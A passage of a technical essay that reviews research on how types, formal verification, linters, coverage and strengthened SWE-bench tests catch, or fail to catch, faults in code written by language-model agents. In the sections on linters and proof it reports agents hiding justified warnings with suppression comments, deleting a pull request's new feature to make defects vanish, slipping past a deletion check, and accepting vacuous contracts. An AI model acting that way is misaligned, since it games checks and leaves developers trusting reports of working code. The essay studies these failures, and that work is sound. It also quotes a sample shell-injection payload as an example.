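- a wrong order, as in `lines[-n:][::-1]`, which returns the lines backwards
- a missing case, as in `lines[-n:]` itself, which doesn't handle zero

Types can help catch missing cases. Some languages let a programmer define a type with two alternatives, "zero" and "positive", and their compilers can reject a function that has no branch for one of them. If `last_lines` had used such a type, it would have needed a branch for zero, though the compiler would still have accepted one that returned the whole log.

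Some experimental evidence supports the saying. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) tests a method that prevents a model writing TypeScript from continuing in any way that the method cannot complete into a well-typed program. This reduced compilation errors and increased the number of working programs, so in some cases the type error must have been what prevented the model from producing a working program. A type check is good at catching slips, such as two arguments of different types in the wrong order. It is much less likely to catch a misunderstanding of the task, because code that carries out the wrong plan can still be well typed.

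### Formal proof

Formal verification is the strongest form of this kind of checking. The programmer writes a contract in a precise language, including a postcondition that describes the result, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets the contract for every permitted input. If the proof succeeds and the verifier is sound, no permitted input can make the program violate the contract.

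Suppose the contract for the log function is "the result has min(n, number of lines) elements". For a three-line log and n = 0, the contract requires an empty list, but `lines[-n:]` returns all three lines, so the verifier rejects it. The verifier accepts `lines[:n]`, which always returns the right number of lines but takes them from the wrong end of the log. The project's only test catches that error but misses the one in `lines[-n:]`.

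If a second condition requires the result to be the end of the log, only one list meets both conditions for each log and each n, so any function that meets them returns what the specification requires. The function would still be wrong if the user wrote "lines" but wanted the last n entries.

A contract can be far weaker than this without causing any error. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a contract that a language model wrote for a Java function that swaps the case of a letter. The postcondition covered only lowercase letters and required only that the result be some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would have satisfied it. The verifier accepted this contract, and it also accepted `ensures true`, which every result satisfies. One way to measure a contract's strength is to plant small faults in the program and count how many of the altered copies fail verification. Of 33 such copies,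 36% failed under the model's contract, compared with 94% under an exact one.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much verification establishes when a model writes both the code and the contract. The study ran Claude Opus 4.7 through an existing system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and translates them into Python. On 164 short exercises with ten attempts each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had proved properties such as that the program finishes, but nothing general about its answer. Only 77.4% of all attempts passed an extended set of tests.

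The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, and the model may have followed it. The result therefore shows that "verified" can mean very little, but not that Opus 4.7 was unable to write a contract. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every component to have a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. Among the Rust programs it fully verified, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. A weak or wrong specification seems the most likely cause, but the translation into Rust or the tests could also be at fault.

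The other 1,316 programs on the second benchmark were verified and passed the tests, but their contracts were often still inadequate. Only 535 passed a further set of checks, which included running the postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs to see whether it distinguished between them.

Contracts from other sources have the same problem, though perhaps less often. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models ready-made specifications and had them write code and proofs to match. They inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. In these cases, the models had met specifications that didn't fully capture the intended tasks.

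A model that writes a specification for existing code can also copy the code's errors into it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that models write for faulty programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was valid and matched the requirement. When a specification accepted the faulty program, it was more often because the code had misled the model than because the specification was merely too weak. In one group of programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 specifications of the first kind and 12 of the second. A model that reads `lines[-n:]` before writing the specification could likewise state that the function returns the whole log when n is zero, and the verifier would then prove that the function always does so.

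## What linters and static analyzers report, and what agents do with it

A linter applies the same rules to every program, whereas a verifier compares each program with a contract written for it. A linter can therefore report only faults that show up as recognisable patterns in the code.

`last_lines` contains no such pattern. The slice `lines[-n:]` is ordinary Python and works wherever n cannot be zero, so common linters have no rule against it. A rule that flagged every slice starting at a negated variable would catch the fault, but it would also flag the correct `lines[-n:] if n > 0 else []`. A linter that requires documentation would report a missing description in both the faulty and repaired versions, so that alert is not evidence about correctness.

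### How a rule works

Most lint rules describe a shape in the program's syntax tree, the nested structure that a parser builds from the text. In this tree, a function call is a node with the function's name and its arguments beneath it. Suppose the log project also contains this line, which asks the operating system's shell to print the end of a file:

```python
subprocess.run("tail -n 20 " + path, shell=True)
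```

If an attacker can set `path` to `app.log; rm -r data`, the shell prints the log and then deletes the `data` folder. A rule against this looks for a call to `subprocess.run` with `shell=True`. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) explains that the security linter Bandit runs such checks on a Python syntax tree, while Semgrep uses rules written in a notation that resembles the code they match. A simple pattern matches the line whether `path` comes from an internet user or from the project's own settings.

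Data-flow analysis tracks where a value comes from. Its rules list sources, where outside data enters the program (typically a web request), and sinks, where that data could do harm (typically a shell command). An analyzer such as CodeQL raises an alert if it finds a route from a source to a sink, even through several functions. This takes longer than matching patterns, and it still goes wrong when the lists don't fit the application. For example, if a log file's path arrives through a company's own messaging library and nobody has listed that library as a source, the analyzer won't raise an alert when the path reaches a sink.

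### Three kinds of alert

| Kind | Example | What an alert implies about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and style | a line that is too long, a badly formed variable name | usually nothing, since the program would run the same way without it |
| Likely bugs | a variable that the code sets but never uses | the code may do something other than its author meant, or may only contain a leftover |
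| Security | text from a user passed to `eval`, which runs it as code | the program may do its task and still let an attacker in, depending on where the text comes from |

Most alerts concern style or maintainability. *LintEval* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran linters on 13,061 short C++, Python and Java programs that had each passed a large set of tests. The linters raised 171,662 alerts, about 13 per program, and 67.3% of them concerned style. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) collected 95,083 warnings from the analyzer SonarQube on open-source Java projects. SonarQube classed 95.4% as "code smells", meaning code that is untidy or hard to maintain, 3.0% as bugs and the rest as security matters. An agent that reports halving a project's alerts may therefore not have changed what the program does.

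A report with no alerts shows only that none of the active rules matched. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to well-known projects and left five others correct. Nine free analyzers with their standard rules raised no alerts on the lines that the correct pull requests changed, but together they found only 8 of the 31 defects. The Rust linter Clippy, which also runs the compiler, found six, and five of the nine tools found none. Most of the missed defects broke project-specific rules, such as which parts of the program may import others.

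CodeAssure, a commercial checker, at least partly detected all 31 planted defects. Wynter works for the company that makes it, and its configuration contained each project's rules, including the types of rule the defects broke. The comparison therefore shows how much project-specific rules can add, but not that CodeAssure is better at analysing code in general.

### A linter inside the edit command

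Linters became part of coding agents early on. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built one into the edit command of *SWE-agent*, which they tested on SWE-bench. After each edit, the linter checked the file for serious errors such as wrong indentation or an extra bracket. If it found one, the command discarded the edit, showed the model the error with the code before and after the edit, and prompted it to try again.

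With GPT-4 Turbo as the model, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of 300 SWE-bench tasks. It solved 15.0% without the linter and 10.3% without any special edit command. The linter version solved only nine more tasks than the version without it, and chance could explain much of that difference. But the agent clearly had trouble editing. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of its runs included at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, which fell to 57.2% after a single failure.

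Even so, about half of the unsolved tasks failed because the agent's solution was wrong or too narrow, and a syntax check can't detect either problem.

Agents now score far higher. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler successor to SWE-agent that works through ordinary shell commands, solved about 74% of tasks on average across several models. Those tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a different subset of the benchmark. The design of the edit command can still make a difference. In *SWE-Edit* (2026), giving the editing to a separate model raised the share of solved tasks from 69.9% to 72.0%. Neither result isolates the effect of a linter, so the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how much a linter would help a current agent.

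More recent work found that giving models every kind of alert can lead them to break working code. Deng and colleagues gave models the working programs from LintEval with their alerts and asked for versions that behaved the same but raised fewer alerts. Only 68.3% of GPT-5.4-mini's versions still passed the tests, compared with 95.4% when the prompt still asked it to improve the code but left out the list of alerts.

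The alerts helped the model find what to clean up. In the programs that still worked, GPT-5.4-mini removed 90.4% of the alerts, after subtracting new ones, when it had the list, compared with 45.4% without it. But longer lists led to more broken programs. Of the programs with a single alert, 82.1% still worked after the clean-up, compared with 63.9% of those with more than ten. Of the broken programs, 82.5% ran but gave wrong answers and only 10.5% failed to build, so a compiler would have caught few of them.

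The models in this experiment had one attempt and could not run the tests. An agent with a good test suite would notice many of these failures. More rounds of linting did not reduce them, however. In a three-round loop with mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4-mini had cleared more alerts by the third round than in the first, but the share of programs that still worked fell from 67.5% to 65.9%.

### Fewer alerts or fewer vulnerabilities?

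Alerts might matter most for security, because ordinary tests rarely include an attack. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write Python programs and then revise them for up to ten rounds, using alerts from the security linter Bandit and the general linter Pylint. The share of programs with security alerts fell from over 40% to about 13%, and the share with style alerts fell from over 80% to as low as 11%.

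The share of programs that passed their tests also rose, by about 10 percentage points. But the prompts included details of failed tests, so the alerts may not have caused that gain. Bandit both guided the revisions and measured the result, so the fall in security alerts doesn't show that the programs became safer.

In one of the study's examples, a function had to count the rows in a database table whose name the caller supplies. Bandit warned that the code built its query by joining pieces of text, which can let an attacker insert commands. GPT-4o applied the standard fix, replacing the table name in the query with a placeholder and passing the name separately. This removed the alert, but SQLite accepts placeholders only for values, not table names. The revised query therefore always fails, and the function catches the error and prints a message instead of returning a count.

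Lunghi and colleagues avoided this circularity by judging security independently of the analyzers. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on three sets of Python tasks:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks, with separate tests for function and security.
- BaxBench has 84 tasks that each require a small web server, which the benchmark then attacks with real exploits.
- RiskyPy has 73 tasks, chosen because analyzers raise alerts on typical solutions. A language model judges whether each program works and whether it is secure.

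The judge's labels on RiskyPy are far from certain. Two experts labelled 50 RiskyPy programs and agreed with each other on 66% of them. The judge agreed with one expert on 74% and with the other on 72%.

Before giving the models any alerts, the researchers measured how well alerts from Bandit and Semgrep predict insecure code. Depending on the model, 62.0% to 87.3% of the working programs on SecEvalPlus failed a security test, and the analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs. An agent that fixed every alert perfectly would therefore leave at least 94% of them insecure. The table gives the figures for DeepSeek's working programs. The last column is calculated from the study's other percentages.

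| Benchmark | Insecure, all working programs | Insecure, if flagged | Insecure, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 75.0% | 61.5% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 38.6% | 42.2% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 47.6% | 27.3% |

On SecEvalPlus and BaxBench, a report with no alerts changes the estimated chance that a program is secure by about one percentage point at most. On RiskyPy, a report with no alerts is real evidence of security, but only about one in ten working programs had one. An alert on RiskyPy is weak evidence of insecurity because secure programs raise alerts nearly as often as insecure ones.

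The researchers then compared several ways of using alerts. In one, called Steering, Semgrep checks the code after each line the model writes. If it raises an alert, the system deletes that line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended remedy to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The prompt includes an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

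For DeepSeek on RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share that were secure rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. A method without any analyzer, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own program, reached 63.5% on the combined measure, so much of the gain may not depend on static analysis. That method produced 18.3 times as much output as unguided generation, however, compared with 1.7 times for Steering. No method significantly improved either Qwen model on RiskyPy, or any of the three models on SecEvalPlus or BaxBench.

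Counting alerts would have made the methods look more effective. Four of the methods passed alerts to the model, and each was tested with three models on RiskyPy, for 12 comparisons. In all 12, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. The independent judge confirmed a significant gain in working, secure programs in only 2 of the comparisons, both with DeepSeek.

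Whether a model could fix the problem behind an alert depended partly on the kind of change required. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one takes little more than a changed import. Removing `eval` usually means rewriting the code around it. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23 programs that had worked. These models wrote single Python files and could not use tools themselves, so an agent that can run its program might do better.

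### Overcompliance

Some alerts flag behaviour that the task requires. BaxBench tells the model to make its server listen on 0.0.0.0, which lets other machines connect, because the tests run outside the server's container. Semgrep has a rule against this address. The rule makes sense for a developer trying out a program on a laptop, who may not want strangers to connect, but following it here would stop the tests from reaching the server.

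Lunghi and colleagues examined 83 cases in which Semgrep raised this alert and the model's unguided program had worked. The models removed the required address in 79 of them, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. The researchers call this overcompliance, and it can look like an improvement in security. With Steering, exploits broke into 22.2% of DeepSeek's servers, down from 32.1%, partly because exploits cannot reach a server that accepts no outside connections. The share of servers that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%.

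The models did not follow every alert. Another rule flags programs that fetch a web address chosen while they run, which many RiskyPy tasks ask for, and DeepSeek kept that behaviour in 53.4% of cases. But telling models to ignore conflicting advice did not make them do so reliably, and Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing conflicting alerts before a model sees them.

Human developers tend to make the opposite mistake. *Enhancing Code Quality with Generative AI* (2025) reports that programmers have long ignored static-analysis warnings, largely because so many are false alarms. Others switch off particular warnings, and *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023), a study of 1,425 Java projects, found misleading suggestions and incorrect assumptions among the reasons. Ignoring a false alarm leaves a working program intact, but the habit also makes developers miss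 real faults. A model that obeys every alert fixes some of those faults but also breaks correct code.

Giving the model less freedom can limit the damage. *WhatsCode* (2025) describes WhatsApp's lint-fixing system, which follows a fixed sequence of steps. The model rewrites only a short piece of code around the alert, and a person reviews the result before it enters the project.

### Silencing the alert

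An agent can also clear an alert without fixing its cause, because most analyzers let programmers suppress alerts, for instance with a comment. In Java code, a `//NOSONAR` comment makes SonarQube ignore every warning on that line. Suppression is the right response to a false alarm, and CodeCureAgent, the system that Joos and colleagues built, is designed to use it. One part of the system decides whether a warning is justified, and another then fixes or suppresses it. The system accepts the change if the project builds, the warning disappears without new ones appearing, and the tests pass.

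CodeCureAgent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, labelled 304 of 1,000 SonarQube warnings (30.4%) as false positives. One of those warnings recommended deleting a private field that no code seemed to use. But the class relied on Lombok, a library that generates code during the build, and deleting the field would have broken the program because the generated code needed it.

The 30.4% is the agent's own estimate. When the researchers checked 100 of these labels by hand, they agreed with 81. In the other 19 cases, the agent had decided to hide a warning that deserved a fix. The system's checks are little help against this error, because a suppression comment removes the warning without changing how the program runs. The checks accepted 303 of the 304 suppressions. The next person or agent to run SonarQube won't see the suppressed warnings. Joos and colleagues told their agent to suppress false positives,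 so these figures don't show how often agents do so unasked.

An agent can also clear an alert by deleting the code that caused it. Wynter ran Claude Code on the 25 faulty pull requests, five times with each of three models. In some runs, the agent was told only to review the change and fix any problems. In others, it got CodeAssure's report, which gave each defect's location and the goal of the repair. CodeAssure can also report when an agent has deleted a file that the pull request added, and Wynter ran the experiment with this check on and off. The table shows how many times in 125 runs the agent got rid of the defects by removing the pull request's new feature, usually by deleting its file.

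| Model | No report | Report, deletion check off | Report, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

With the report and the deletion check, 69% of Haiku's runs ended in a repair that compiled and kept the feature, compared with 26% without the report. The share was 90% for Sonnet, compared with 46%, and 93% for Fable, compared with 45%. The agents that had the report also had different instructions and sometimes a second session, so the report may not account for the whole gain. Some agents still got past the check by keeping the file but deleting the part of the feature that broke the rule. Agents did this in 21 of the Python runs that were first counted as repairs, across all versions of the experiment.

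The report could also make an agent stop too early. One pull request added a required argument to a function but did not update four calls to it. CodeAssure reported only one of the four. In four of five runs with the report, Haiku corrected that call and stopped, and CodeAssure then reported nothing more. Without the report, Haiku fixed the problem completely in all five runs.

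## Faults that a passing test suite misses

A test can catch a wrong value of the right type, which a type checker cannot. But a test suite can still miss a fault if no test runs the faulty code, or none covers the case in which it goes wrong. It can also miss a fault when a test does cover that case but no assertion checks the part of the result that is wrong.

The log project's only test uses n = 2, so it never exercises the case n = 0. Suppose a developer adds a test for that case:

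```python
def test_zero():
    result = last_lines(["a", "b", "c"], 0)
    assert isinstance(result, list)
```

The function returns all three lines instead of none, but the test passes because it checks only that the result is a list. To detect the fault, a test must call the function with n = 0 and assert that the result is empty. The Django test that Gao documented had the same weakness. It called `flush()`, but its assertion could hold even if that call did nothing.

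### Coverage

A coverage tool records which parts of a program run during the tests. Line coverage is the share of lines that ran. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at decision points that occurred, so an `if` is fully covered only if the tests make its condition both true and false.

Suppose the log project replaces its tests with two new ones, both using the log "a", "b", "c". The first expects "c" for n = 1, and the second expects all three lines for n = 3. The body of `last_lines` is a single line with no branches, `return lines[-n:]`, so either test alone gives full coverage. Both tests pass, but the function is still wrong for n = 0.

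Now suppose someone had written the function correctly, with zero as a separate case:

```python
def last_lines(lines: list[str], n: int) -> list[str]:
    if n == 0:
        return []
    return lines[-n:]
```

The same two tests run the `if` and the last line but never `return []`. Line coverage of the body is two lines out of three, and branch coverage is one outcome out of two. The correct function therefore gets lower coverage than the faulty one. A coverage tool can only point to existing code that did not run, so it cannot reveal a case the programmer forgot to write.

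Coverage also does not measure what the tests assert. Adding `test_zero` would raise the correct function's coverage to 100%, even though that test accepts any list. Low coverage is still useful to know about, because tests cannot have checked lines they never ran, but high coverage does not show that they checked the lines they did run.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would detect a fault. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails and "survives" if all of them pass, which means the tests do not distinguish it from the original.

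Here are four mutants of `lines[-n:]` and what they return in the two tests:

| Mutant | n = 1 (expected: c) | n = 3 (expected: a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| `lines[n:]` | b, c | nothing |
| `lines[:-n]` | a, b | nothing |
| `lines[-n-1:]` | b, c | a, b, c |
| `lines[:]` | a, b, c | a, b, c |

The test with n = 1 kills all four mutants. The test with n = 3 kills only the first two, so it would be weaker on its own, even though it gives the same coverage.

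A suite that kills all four mutants still misses the fault at zero. Every mutant is a modified copy of the faulty function, so the tests only have to distinguish that function from worse versions of it.

Mutating the correct function gives a different result. If we replace its condition `n == 0` with `False`, it never takes the special case and behaves exactly like the faulty `lines[-n:]`. The tests with n = 1 and n = 3 both pass, so this mutant survives, which shows that no test checks zero. Mutation testing can therefore expose a missing case, but here it does so only for someone who already has a version that handles it. Benchmark builders have one because each task comes with a reference patch, but an agent checking its own `lines[-n:]` does not.

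Not every mutant that survives the test suite reveals a weakness in the tests. If `n` is never negative, changing `n == 0` to `n <= 0` makes no difference, so no valid test can detect the change. Someone has to separate these equivalent mutants from the faulty ones before drawing conclusions about the tests.

### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

By 2015, researchers in automatic program repair had found wrong patches that passed weak tests, and the EvalPlus project later found the same problem in benchmarks of short exercises. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used coverage and mutation to write stronger tests for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers then ran the new tests on leading agents' changes that had passed the original tests.

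In the first stage, the model GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes new tests that include unusual inputs. A technique called program slicing then picks out the lines that these tests ought to cover. It starts from the lines that the reference patch changed and adds the lines that affect them or depend on them. Suppose a patch changes the line that sets `recent` in this function:

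```python
def report(path, n):
    lines = read_log(path)
    print("reading", path)
    recent = lines[-n:]
    return "\n".join(recent)
```

The slice extends back to the line that sets `lines`, because the changed line uses that value, and forward to the `return`, which uses `recent`. It leaves out the `print`, which is unrelated to the change. A coverage tool then lists the lines in the slice that no test has run, and GPT-5 adds tests to run them. The slice stays within one function or class, so it can miss effects elsewhere in the program.

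In the second stage, GPT-5 looks for wrong behaviour that the tests would still miss. It writes up to two variants of the reference patch for each task, each meant to be plausible and pass the original tests but be wrong. If a variant also passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test that the reference patch passes and the variant fails.

One such variant concerned Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The task was to make a file reader case-insensitive, including for "NO", the marker for a missing value. The reference patch converts the marker to uppercase before comparing it. GPT-5's variant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the tests contained only the first two spellings.

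### What the stronger tests rejected

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 accepted changes from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. On 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%), at least one accepted change failed. The top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

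These figures also give a rough value for f, the share of wrong changes that pass. If we assume that the new tests are correct and that every change that failed the original tests was wrong, TRAE got 37.8% of the tasks wrong. Its wrong changes passed the original tests on 16.6% of all tasks, so f was about 0.44. If some of the changes that the original tests rejected were right, f was higher.

Most of the gains came from the tests GPT-5 wrote at the start and from tests based on the wrong variants. The initial tests exposed a wrongly accepted change on 190 tasks. Adding tests for uncovered lines raised the number only to 198, and adding tests based on the variants raised it to 251, though some of that last increase may have come simply from having more tests.

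In the version of their paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the rejected changes by their main error. They attributed 46 to wrong logic, 29 to incomplete fixes, 13 to values of the wrong type and 12 to mishandled boundary cases, such as empty input. `lines[-n:]` would belong in the last group. In an earlier version, they had classified 35 of 100 changes as incomplete fixes and only 7 as type errors, so these groups are not sharply defined.

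The tests were no better in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best agent solved only 45.89% of the tasks. The researchers also strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, and on 97 of them (64.7%), at least one change that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. This rate is likely higher than it would be across the whole benchmark, because they sampled only tasks that some agent had passed.

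### The Django password

One of the tasks was to change how Django opens PostgreSQL's command-line client, so that it used Python's `subprocess.run` and passed the database password in an environment variable, `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables have to be text, so the reference patch uses `str(passwd)` to convert the password if necessary.

Twenty-five changes passed the original tests without converting the password to a string. They work for a password such as "secret", the kind the original test uses, but fail if the password is entered in the settings as the number 123456. All 25 fail the strengthened test, which uses a number.

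Coverage would not have revealed the gap, because the original test already runs the line that sets the variable, but only with text.

Yu and colleagues count the missing conversion as a violation of the requirement, but that is debatable. Their account of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and a maintainer could reasonably say that a password should be text. The 25 rejections are correct only if Django is supposed to accept a number as a password.

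### Are the new tests too strict?

GPT-5 could see the reference patch when it wrote the new tests, so the tests might check for details of that patch that the issue never required. SWE-ABS has several safeguards against this.

First, GPT-5 reviews its own tests for needless detail. In another Astropy task, a test required the exact text of an error message. After the review, the test checked only for a few key words and the names of the relevant columns.

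Some of the variants meant to be wrong turn out to be correct, and these provide another safeguard by exposing tests that are too strict. In one case, GPT-5 described how its variant broke the program, but the code differed from the reference patch only by a missing comment. Three models vote on whether each variant behaves like the reference patch. If they decide that it does but it fails a test, GPT-5 loosens the test. On a sample of 100 variants, the models' verdicts matched human verdicts 98% of the time.

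Finally, the researchers inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and corrected 53 tasks (10.6%) whose tests were still too strict. In one of these, the issue asked only that pytest stop crashing when it tried to display certain values. The reference patch fixed the crash but also cut the displayed values to 42 characters, and a generated test required that limit.

The automatic safeguards had failed on about one task in nine, so the headline figure depends on the manual corrections. Leaving out all 53 tasks reduces the rejected changes to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total. Even this figure depends on the inspection having found every over-strict test. Yu and colleagues define a wrong change as one that passes the old tests and fails the new ones, and they don't estimate how many rejections were still mistaken after the corrections. The count could also be too low, since two variants per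 task won't represent every mistake an agent can make.

### Running all the tests and comparing behaviour

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first took 877 accepted changes by three earlier agents and ran all the test files in each repository, not just the ones that SWE-bench runs. After they excluded flaky tests and tests of coding style, an average of 7.8% of the changes failed a test that the reference patch passed.

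One of these changes altered how Django encodes session data, the information it keeps about a visitor between page loads. The change passed the tests in the files that SWE-bench ran. A test in another file decodes data in the old format, and it failed because the new encoding didn't match.

The researchers then had a model, GPT-4o mini, write tests that would pass with the agent's change and fail with the reference patch, or the reverse. They found that 29.6% of the accepted changes behaved differently from the reference patch. A difference is not always an error, so they examined 77 of these changes by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right. For the other 51, the issue did not contain enough information to decide.

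From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all accepted changes were wrong. If the undecidable changes were all wrong too, the share would be about 31%. The range is wide mainly because of vague issues, and better tests alone could not narrow it.

One of the 22 wrong changes was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When a setting called `evaluate` was off, creating an ordinary point failed with an error that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. The agent's change skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. This fixed ordinary points but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy is supposed to reject and the tests did not include.

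In 8 of the 22 cases, the agent introduced the error by changing behaviour that the reference patch did not change. Maintainers usually write tests for their own fix, and those tests may not cover the agent's extra changes.

### Three sets of tests for the same changes

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system with the same first author as SWE-ABS, found far fewer wrong changes. It used GPT-4o to write extra tests and identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were too weak. One task, for the plotting library seaborn, required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both the x and the y data, so a change that failed when only x had gaps still passed.

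On the 26 tasks, 92 of 584 accepted changes (15.7%) were wrong. These tasks were already known to have weak tests, so we can't compare this rate directly with the 19.78% from SWE-ABS. SWE-ABS ran UTBoost's tests on its own 11,041 changes, and only 105 (about 1%) failed.

UTBoost also found that SWE-bench's grading program, which read test names from the printed log, could miss a result when an entry ran over two lines. Correcting this changed the records for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong code changes that had counted as solutions. Adding the new tests raised the number of wrong changes found to 169.

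*Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents STING, a system that also starts from wrong variants of the reference patch. Some variants come from 32 standard edits, such as changing where a slice starts, and others from GPT-5 mini. On 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one variant passed all the original tests. The standard edits produced passing variants on only 50 tasks, and GPT-5 mini on 380. The standard edit that produced the most passing variants replaces a condition with `False`, the same edit that turned the correct log function into the faulty one.

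STING's 77% is higher than the 50.2% from SWE-ABS because STING counts tasks whose tests would accept some wrong change that a model or a tool can invent, while SWE-ABS counts tasks whose tests accepted a wrong change that an agent had actually submitted. Despite STING's filters, a few of the changes that passed its tests may also behave exactly like the reference patch.

Li and colleagues looked at the survivors for 77 tasks by hand to see why the tests had missed them. In 64 of the tasks, the tests had not exercised the right case:

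- In 43, they tried too few inputs.
- In 15, they skipped a path through the code that the patch also affected.
- In 6, they ignored the program's surroundings. The Django password task is an example, because its test never starts with `PGPASSWORD` already set.

In the other 13 tasks, the tests ran the relevant code but asserted too little. One Django fix was supposed to make looping over a paginated list produce `Page` objects. The test turned the result into a plain list and compared the contents, so it also accepted variants that returned raw data. At least for these variants, missing cases were much more common than weak assertions.

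STING then generated tests to reject the survivors. It kept a test only if the reference patch passed it, both as written and after rewrites that didn't change its behaviour, such as renaming variables. This left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. The new tests rejected about 8.5% of the changes that had counted as solutions, and the scores of the ten leading agents fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. Li and colleagues checked 66 of the rejections and found 65 justified and one doubtful.

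Several agents appear in both the STING and SWE-ABS studies, so we can compare how the same leaderboard entries score under each set of tests:

| Agent | Original tests | UTBoost | STING | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.8% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 76.2% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 75.8% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

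The agents' changes are the same in every column, so the differences come from the tests. UTBoost used an older model and did not search systematically for behaviour that the existing tests did not check. STING did search for it, but used a smaller model than SWE-ABS and added tests for fewer than half of the tasks. It also discarded 23% of its candidate tests because they seemed to depend on details of the reference patch.

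A lower rejection rate can mean that the tests miss more wrong changes or that they reject fewer right ones. The scores don't show which, so the true share of wrong changes among those that pass SWE-bench Verified is uncertain. Estimates around 10% and 20% both have reasonable support, but the 1% that UTBoost's tests detect is almost certainly too low.

### An audit of contest programs

The rate is much lower for programming contest solutions checked by a contest site's hidden tests. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, examined 20,375 programs that had passed the hidden tests for 106 problems on AtCoder, a programming contest site. Coding agents received each problem's statement and one correct solution, and wrote test inputs without seeing the programs under audit or the official tests. Inputs from OpenAI's Codex exposed 589 faulty programs, or 2.9%.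 Inputs from five agents together exposed 906, or 4.4%.

One likely reason for the lower rate is that experts build contest suites to reject wrong programs by strangers, while a developer who adds a test to a pull request mainly wants to confirm that one fix works. Contest problems are also more precise. The researchers left out problems with several acceptable answers, so each remaining input had one right output, and they rarely had to guess what a problem's writer wanted. The programs came from human contestants, so the result doesn't show how often agents write faulty code that passes.

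To confirm a fault, Xie and colleagues required an input that obeyed the problem's rules and an expected output on which eight accepted programs agreed. Even so, further checks removed 140 of the 729 repeatable failures that Codex's inputs produced. Of these, 15 were only rounding differences. In the other 125, a vote among more accepted programs favoured the program that had seemed wrong, and 123 of those cases concerned a single problem. A mistake in one expected output can therefore make many correct programs look faulty, which is a reason for caution about the larger SWE-bench figures too.

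### The tests an agent can run

The tests discussed so far are ones that graders run after an agent has finished. An agent can usually run the project's existing suite while it works, but that suite often passed with the bug present. In that case, another pass is no evidence that the bug is gone. To get that evidence, the agent needs a test that fails on the old code.

For a security bug, this test is often a proof of concept, an input that triggers the bug and typically crashes the program. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, studied how much it proves when the crash stops. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, and put each agent's change through four checks:

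1. The project still builds.
2. The proof of concept doesn't cause the crash in any of ten runs.
3. The project's existing tests pass.
4. The tests that the maintainers added with their own fix also pass.

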